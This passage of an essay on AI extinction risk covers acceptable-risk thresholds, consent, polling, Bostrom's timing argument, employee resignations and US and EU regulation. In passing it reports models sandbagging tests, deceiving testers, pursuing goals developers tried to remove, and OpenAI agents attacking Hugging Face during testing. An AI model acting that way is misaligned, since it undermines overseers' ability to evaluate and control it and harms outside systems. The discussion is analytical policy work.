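Russell contrasted his limit with the estimates of AI leaders and other experts, which he put at around 25 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because Russell's limit is for one year and most of the leaders' estimates have no date. Amodei's 25 percent also covers bad outcomes short of extinction. Spread evenly over a century, a 25 percent risk would be about 0.3 percent a year, nearly 300,000 times Russell's limit. Even if only one in a hundred of the bad outcomes meant extinction, the risk of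 extinction would be almost 3,000 times his limit.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That is roughly 1 percent a year, a million times the risk Russell thinks people would accept.

### Who has to prove it

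Häggström does not give his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 percent. He admits that others may dispute this, but argues that developers, like applicants for a reactor licence, have the burden of showing that the risk is small before they release a model.

He does not think the companies' safety tests meet it. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, and users have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. A clever model might also recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI updated its testing framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging among the abilities it was not yet testing for. Testers also have to run a model to test it, so they would be the first people exposed to one that was dangerously good at manipulation.

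His example is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that "further research is needed" to understand such risks. He finds this eerily similar to how the Manhattan Project physicists ended by calling for more work on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone.

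Putting the burden of proof on developers seems fair, since they chose to create the danger and know the most about it. A guarantee is a lot to ask, however, because the law on reactors requires only "reasonable assurance" and no one can prove mathematically that a model is harmless.

Saunders suggests a standard that developers might be able to meet. They would write out the argument that a model is safe, and that argument would have to convince outside scientists and be supported by extensive tests. He would not accept a model that had behaved dangerously if the developers had patched that behaviour without understanding it. He also wants the expected benefits to be far larger than the expected costs, perhaps ten times as large, to allow for mistakes in the calculation.

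### Eight billion vetoes

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent however good the odds are, and the Nuremberg Code required the same of scientists who experiment on people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not work for large projects, which would count against requiring it of AI companies. If every person affected could refuse, any one of them could stop a dam or a power station, and most of the technology that has made people richer would never have existed. If a majority could overrule the others, he thought it wrong to call the result informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

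Häggström accepts this, but says the companies still need the collective consent of the public. He has in mind elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Reactor licensing shows one form collective consent can take within a country. Elected representatives passed the law, and neighbours could demand a hearing but had no veto. A vote in Congress would be much weaker consent to a risk of extinction, because only about 4 percent of the people at risk live in the United States. A treaty would cover more of them, although many governments that could sign one do not answer to voters.

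It is also doubtful that a majority is entitled to accept a serious risk of death on behalf of the people it outvotes. Majorities have this power to some extent, for example when a parliament votes for war. They do not usually have it over foreigners who have done nothing to them, and children and people not yet born could not take part in any vote.

Saunders treats consent as a matter of degree. He thinks that people facing such a decision should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, including from people outside the United States, and should never leave the decision to those with a great deal of money or power at stake. The companies could seek much broader authority than they do, even without a world parliament.

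Aaronson objects to all such demands. When critics asked who had given OpenAI the right to release its models, he asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody voted on those, and they changed everything. The comparison is a good reply to people who complain only that AI will disrupt their lives. It is a weaker reply to people who fear catastrophe, because some AI developers, unlike the makers of the first cars, have said that their own technology might kill everyone.

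### What Americans tell pollsters

Several polls followed the industry's warnings in September 2026. The research centre AP-NORC ran the largest one described here from 24 to 28 September, surveying 2,140 American adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too quickly.

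Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online in a poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times reported that 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. When asked which mattered more, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose keeping the United States ahead of the rest of the world.

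Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most also thought the country had to compete with China.

How many people seem to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded, since a person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October about the risks of AI's growth, only 33 percent said there was a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

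Answering a poll is not the same as giving or refusing consent, and these polls covered only Americans. They measured people's views on the pace of AI development and their worry about it, not what chance of extinction they would accept in return for cures. Still, the results make it hard for a company to claim that the public has quietly agreed to the present speed.

### Bostrom's argument for going ahead

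People who die while the world waits for safer AI have not consented to the delay either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make people worry about AI, bases his case for proceeding on this point. Russell and others compare AI development to Russian roulette, and Russell told a reporter in February 2026 that governments were letting companies play it "with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

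His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone immediately is below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

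The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three, which is still higher than most risk estimates that alarm people.

Building superintelligence can be delayed, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 25 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a wait of about 2.8 years. The launch would then go ahead with a risk of just under 19 percent. In the model, waiting longer would lose more life to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would save.

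Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double the rest of their life or kill them immediately. He finds that allowing for some of this reluctance lengthens the wait but doesn't change the overall picture. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to work with. He therefore advises developing the technology quickly, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

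Bostrom lists many ways an earlier pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer hardware would keep improving during the pause, so progress might be explosive when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Aaronson gives the example of activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were sure they were protecting the world, but in his view they made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change.

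This is the most serious defence of taking a large risk, and it shows that people who want a delay have to account for the harm it would do. But Bostrom considers only people alive today, so the loss of all future generations counts for nothing. He says so openly, and in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. In a discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong, a reader objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end, and the person who replied agreed that they do.

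The comparison with surgery is also weak because a surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation, a difference Bostrom does not discuss. Here one operation would be performed on eight billion people, including healthy children who could expect to live another seventy years, and Bostrom himself says that the old, sick and poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. Häggström complains that the paper has "not a word about consent" and calls this elitist. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

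Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations literally, although Bostrom says that they do not on their own support any particular policy. The fear has some basis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whose newsletter is widely followed in the industry, soon summarized Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

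### When the probabilities are guesses

Another objection is that none of these numbers means much. Russell told the court that he did not know where the 25 percent estimate came from, except that it was an expert's best guess. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he got his own figure by taking the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his most worried friends considered sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends might accept, which does give about 2 percent.

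If the numbers are guesses, nobody should base a law on the difference between 10 and 20 percent. The same doubt applies to Bostrom's launch dates, which depend on a starting risk and a rate of safety progress that no one has measured. This doubt does not help the companies much, though, because if developers have to show that the risk is small, admitting that they cannot estimate it means they have not done so.

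Critics of the companies cannot argue from ignorance alone either, because their case, like Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity, needs some evidence that the danger is serious. Häggström relies partly on experiments in which current models deceived their testers or pursued goals that their developers had tried to remove. Those experiments show that the developers do not fully control their models, but not how likely extinction is.

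### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Some critics of AI companies think the whole discussion is a distraction. Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated decisions affect people. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares the AI industry with the American cigarette companies whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a better method, because talking about enormous future dangers makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

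Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. None of the executives who signed the call stopped work, and Musk founded xAI that same month. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the act. Earlier official documents on the risks of AI, including the Commission's own from 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society.

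He does not claim to have proof of a plan. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. His account fits what has happened since. The Pulse of NH reports that after the warnings of 2026, President Trump met several technology leaders and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

But Altman was already giving these warnings in early 2015, before he had an AI company to protect. Häggström and Russell give the same warning and want much stricter laws, which would cost the companies money. The public does not seem to have forgotten more immediate harms either. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

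Kayser-Bril suspects that AI developers' leaders exaggerate the risk to escape regulation. If they do, the charge of recklessness against them is weaker, but they have misled the governments that were deciding how to protect people from the harms AI was already causing.

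## How responsibility is shared among executives, staff, investors and governments, 2025 to 2026

The leaders of AI companies get most of the blame for the risks their companies take, but they could not take those risks alone. Researchers build the models, shareholders pay for them and governments allow the work. Each group can say that another is in charge, which usually leads to the problem of many hands.

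### Who should act, according to 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The definition of responsibility combined a group's obligation to take the lead, its skills and resources for dealing with the risk, and its contribution to the harm.

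Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for most risks, and one expert thought they had even more responsibility than private companies. The public got 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

A score of 5 is an opinion about who should act, and does not mean that anyone has done wrong. An actor may also fit one of the three parts of the definition better than another. A government, for example, may have the strongest duty to control a dangerous model but employ few people who understand it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the parts separately, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

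The ratings are not shares of a fixed total, so a high rating for governments does not lower the rating for developers. If two parents leave a toddler alone beside a pond, each is fully responsible. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless warn of an "accountability sink", another term for the problem of many hands. They think developers and governments could fail together, because competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage and gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

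In a companion study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge the risks the experts thought they should address. They examined 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They found no apparent relationship between how responsible a company was for a risk and whether it mentioned that risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

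A company may manage a risk well without writing about it, so the result does not prove neglect. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies at the time. Both have been among the most vocal in warning about catastrophe, though acknowledging a danger does not guarantee avoiding it.

The seven groups did not include investors. The experts rated each kind of developer as a single group, so their ratings do not distinguish the responsibility of a chief executive from that of a director or a junior engineer.

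### Who can stop a release

A chief executive can usually stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Jasper Jackson wrote in the AI newsletter Transformer that this looked like a good decision but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

Stopping a release can also be too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so the public was exposed to a model it could not yet use. The power to decide whether to train a model and what to let it do inside the company matters more. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests after incidents of this kind. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun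 training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

A board of directors can in principle overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

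Directors who cannot remove a chief executive can still demand written reasons for a release, bring in outside experts, or resign and say why. A director who does none of these can hardly claim to be powerless. But the events at OpenAI suggest that a chief executive with loyal staff holds more of the power, and so more of the responsibility, than the company's legal documents imply.

Those events also show how powerful staff can be when they act together. Any one of the 700 could have left without much effect, but together they reversed a board decision and brought back the chief executive in less than a week. They could presumably have used the same power to delay a model.

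### Warnings from employees

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

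Two of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He later clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself.

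Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that commercial incentives also keep developers building AI. In a thread posted in a personal capacity, he said that researchers have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", but nothing that reliably aligns them. He said the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to train their successors. He also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

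If Marks is right about that, the people with the most power to slow AI development are also the most aware of the danger, and it is harder to blame everyone equally for a catastrophe. The statements are good evidence that employees believe the risk is real, but not of how large it is.

Coxon's accusation was about the race, and he did not allege any particular misconduct by Anthropic. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would under pressure. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

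In July, many other employees had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic.

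The letter asked only for the means to slow down later. It still matters that so many people signed, because none of them can now say they were unaware of the problem. Signing may be most of what a junior engineer can do, but Amodei can do much more because he also decides what his company trains.

### Staying to make it safer

Marks said he stayed because he hoped his safety research would reduce the chance of extinction. An employee who stays can see models the public cannot, test them before release and object to bad decisions. An outsider may learn that a model is dangerous only after it has caused harm.

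Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants employees to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to resign and speak publicly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that this pressure has achieved a lot for the little effort people have put into it. Companies need talented staff and fear that those staff will decide they work for the bad guys.

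The main problem with staying at an AI company is that safety work can speed the company up as well as restrain it. Suppose a researcher finds a way to stop a model from deceiving its users. If the company would have released the model anyway, she has made the release safer. If it would have waited for a fix, she has brought the release forward, along with any dangers she missed. Someone deciding whether to stay has to judge which kind of company they work for while relying on managers who want them to stay.

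Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, thinks that safety work at AI companies is not slowing the race enough. In *Transformer* on 8 October 2026, he wrote that this work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship (Bengio 2026). He asked researchers who put safety first to leave. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources, and said he did not want to judge those who stayed.

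Bengio also said that he had deceived himself for years, playing down colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and telling himself that someone would fix any serious dangers in time. He has an interest in the choice he recommends, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. But his account of those years is believable because it reflects badly on him.

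Employees also have a financial reason to believe that staying is right. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public made many of them millionaires and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*. This gives them a reason to check their arguments for staying more carefully, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

### Leaving, with or without a fuss

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and explained his decision about two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because they may be taking part in enormous harm, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He thought governments were unlikely to restrain the companies while nobody outside could see what the companies were doing,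 so he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

The replaceability argument only partly applies to Benton's choice. Another researcher may fill his old job, but far fewer people have worked inside a frontier developer and are willing to inspect one from outside. Only a few people can make this choice, because METR and similar groups employ a tiny fraction of the people the companies do.

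People who leave can also inform the public. Joseph Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, but Coxon posted a warning that had more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing.

But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November he agreed that they were "blood money" and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). This is the replaceability argument again, though he had resigned partly because he rejected "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep working. Profiting from the company he criticizes doesn't make his warning false. He also said he was not sure that leaving had been right, and that he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research.

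Other departures followed. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, left and criticized the industry's culture. He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of checks that an ordinary human mistake could not cause a disaster (Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*).

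### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

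Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company is entitled to protect some secrets, including information that would help people steal or misuse a model. But it can use the same confidentiality rules to punish an employee who tells an evaluator something embarrassing. If the company alone decides whether an employee exposed a legitimate secret or only embarrassed it, staff will be cautious even when the company acts in good faith.

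An engineer who stays silent because they would lose their job for speaking up has a partial excuse, though a weak one if the danger is as great as many engineers believe. The judges in the Krupp case had little sympathy for defendants who risked only their jobs. A manager who made it risky to speak up is more to blame than the person who kept quiet.

### Whether to shame the people who work there

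Some critics want to make working at a frontier AI developer shameful. They argue that people judge individuals more readily than they judge abstract forces such as competition, and that warnings about extinction sound insincere from someone who stays friendly with the people bringing it about. They also say that years of polite discussion have not slowed the AI race, and that high salaries help employees ignore their doubts.

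Opponents of stigma distinguish between doing something wrong and being a bad person. They argue that calling an engineer evil ends a conversation that might have changed the engineer's mind. Comparisons with Nazi officials are especially likely to end it, and they treat a possible future crime as one already committed. Activists have shamed other industries, with disputed results.

Stigma could work because the companies compete hard for staff, but it could first drive out the people who care most. Suppose a hundred people work on a model and twenty of them would refuse to help with a reckless release. If shame persuades those twenty to leave quietly, the company keeps eighty researchers, none of whom would refuse. A campaign that asked people to refuse particular tasks would avoid some of this problem, and would be fairer to safety researchers than one that condemned all staff.

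Critics can also target the company. On 18 November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want faster AI development. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

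Anthropic had already answered much of this by arguing that a careful company at the front improves the others. It had also said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Huamani reported. The company's defence and the statement could both be right, because a developer may be more careful than its competitors and still be unsafe.

### What a shareholder owes

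Investors in an AI company share the profit if it succeeds, but they can usually lose only the money they put in, so if the company causes a disaster, most of the loss falls on other people. This is true of any limited company, but the gap between what investors can lose and the total possible loss is much wider when a disaster could kill everyone.

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish a prospectus describing its risks. Anthropic's acknowledged existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). A prospectus exists to protect investors, so it does nothing directly for people who buy no shares, but it does make it harder for shareholders to claim that they didn't know about the danger.

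Investors' further obligations depend largely on their influence. Someone who buys a few shares from another investor gives the company no new money and has almost no say in its decisions. A fund that invests billions in a private company can set conditions before paying, such as outside safety evaluations or a rule that the board must approve each major training run. If such an investor asks only about revenue, it shares responsibility for the result.

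Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the public, can sue the directors for failing to do so. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, a stake that a pension fund could easily hold.

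Selling shares is a weak way for investors to meet this responsibility, because the buyer may care less. Voting and suing may achieve more. Disclosure can also help. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found listed British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 percent, relative to European competitors, once they had to report them. Investors might learn less from reports on the risk of losing control of AI, however, because that risk is much harder to measure than emissions.

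A founder with most of the votes can outvote all the other shareholders, but those shareholders still chose to finance a company they could not control.

### Whether international law already obliges states to act

Governments have more power than executives, staff or investors, and may already have a legal duty to use it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

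Their argument begins with the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. The three lawyers think this has become a general principle of international law and therefore covers AI.

Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life, which human rights treaties protect and which they consider binding even on states that have not signed one. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must also take steps to protect them from others. Putting the two together, they conclude that a state must regulate private AI companies even though nobody can establish how likely a catastrophe is.

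The companies have no such duty, because human rights law binds states. The United Nations' 2011 principles ask businesses to respect human rights but are not legally binding. If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that does nothing about the danger is breaking international law, but the company that creates it is not.

Climate cases give the argument some support. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated its residents' rights by doing too little about climate change, though private activity caused much of the pollution. But the court could rely on decades of climate science. For AI, judges would have to accept a threat whose probability experts dispute, and the lawyers admit that the exact legal meaning of the precautionary principle is still debated.

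A government could also use the right to life to defend faster AI development. Druzin and colleagues point out that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect life. Nick Bostrom's argument about people who die while waiting for cures could be put in the same legal terms. The lawyers answer that no research goal could justify the extinction of humanity. That is surely true, but the dispute is about how much risk of extinction a state may allow.

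These duties are also hard to enforce. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but declared that its courts cannot enforce the treaty without further legislation. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The European Court of Human Rights can order Switzerland to do more, but has no power over the countries where most frontier developers operate. A duty that no court can enforce still gives other governments grounds to complain.

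### Whether inaction by governments excuses the companies

If a town never sets a speed limit and a driver goes through it at a hundred miles an hour, the council has failed, but the driver is no less reckless. Similarly, a government's failure to regulate AI mostly adds to the number of people at fault.

If a regulator examines a model, has all the company's evidence and allows its release, the company can reasonably say that it relied on an independent judgment. Some of the blame for a mistake then passes to the regulator. A company that hid bad test results could not say this, and neither could a company that nobody inspected, even if no regulator objected to the release.

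Some demands on the companies are unreasonable because governments have not acted. Benton points out that companies agreeing to joint restraint would risk prosecution under competition law. Congress could remove that risk. If the companies want such an agreement and the law prevents it, Congress bears most of the blame for its absence, but each company is still answerable for what it can do alone.

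A company also loses much of this excuse if it helped keep the government weak. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Wiblin reports that the company also quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt training only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court in Washington. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

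Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 percent chance of extinction in the following year would clearly meet that test. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. There is a decent case for making such orders hard to get, since a president could use them to punish a company for political reasons. But a developer that proposes these limits cannot later say it would have stopped if the government had told it to.

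Other governments have less influence over the companies, but even a country with no frontier developer can pay for safety research, offer jobs to people who want to leave the companies, and press Washington and Beijing for an agreement. Canada and Germany, for example, committed more than $200 million to Bengio's LawZero in October 2026. A global catastrophe would kill their citizens too, so these governments have as strong a duty to protect them as the United States has to protect its own, even though they can do much less.

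## What regulators and courts can do to AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw two AI models, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Officials had more power over AI than the lack of a licensing law suggests, but most of it came from informal pressure or statutes meant for other things. Courts can make a developer pay for harm after it happens, and opponents of the AI race are now asking a court to act before harm occurs.

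### How Washington stopped a model

Early that month President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework through which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly created no licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it. On paper, the framework gives no one the power to block a model's release, and companies that stay out face no penalty.

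On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The department let the models return on 1 July. In the meantime, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said such vetting should not become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE.

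A person who wilfully breaks export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years and be fined up to $1 million per violation, and companies have little chance of overturning the department's decisions in court. But the law fits AI models poorly. It treats giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department itself has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The department could instead have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 Trump's officials rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

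Several critics concluded that the government had created a licensing system while denying it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a preapproval regime in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) said the administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called the government's approach an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The article also voiced a suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for trying to limit how the military used its models.

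The main fault of the arrangement is that nobody outside the government can easily check that suspicion. Companies cannot find out in advance what they have to prove, and the public has no way to learn why officials let a model through.

The White House again relied on voluntary commitments when executives of six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and the auditor (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Elon Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own (Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026)).

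### State and European law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report on each new model when they release it and tell the state's emergency services office about any critical safety incident within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a company to hold a model back.

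New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a version that banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Illinois has gone further than either state in one respect, by requiring safety audits.

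The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine the model, require changes and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

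The act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, so it largely does not cover a model that a developer trains and uses only in its own offices in California.

| Source of power | Who can stop a model | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Nobody, on paper | Government access up to 30 days before release | None |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Whenever it treats access to the model as a controlled export | $1 million and 20 years in prison per wilful violation |
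| California's SB 53 | Nobody | – | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Once the company offers the model in Europe, if it breaks the rules or the model poses a serious systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model, though some of the danger now arises during training.

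### The intrusion into Hugging Face

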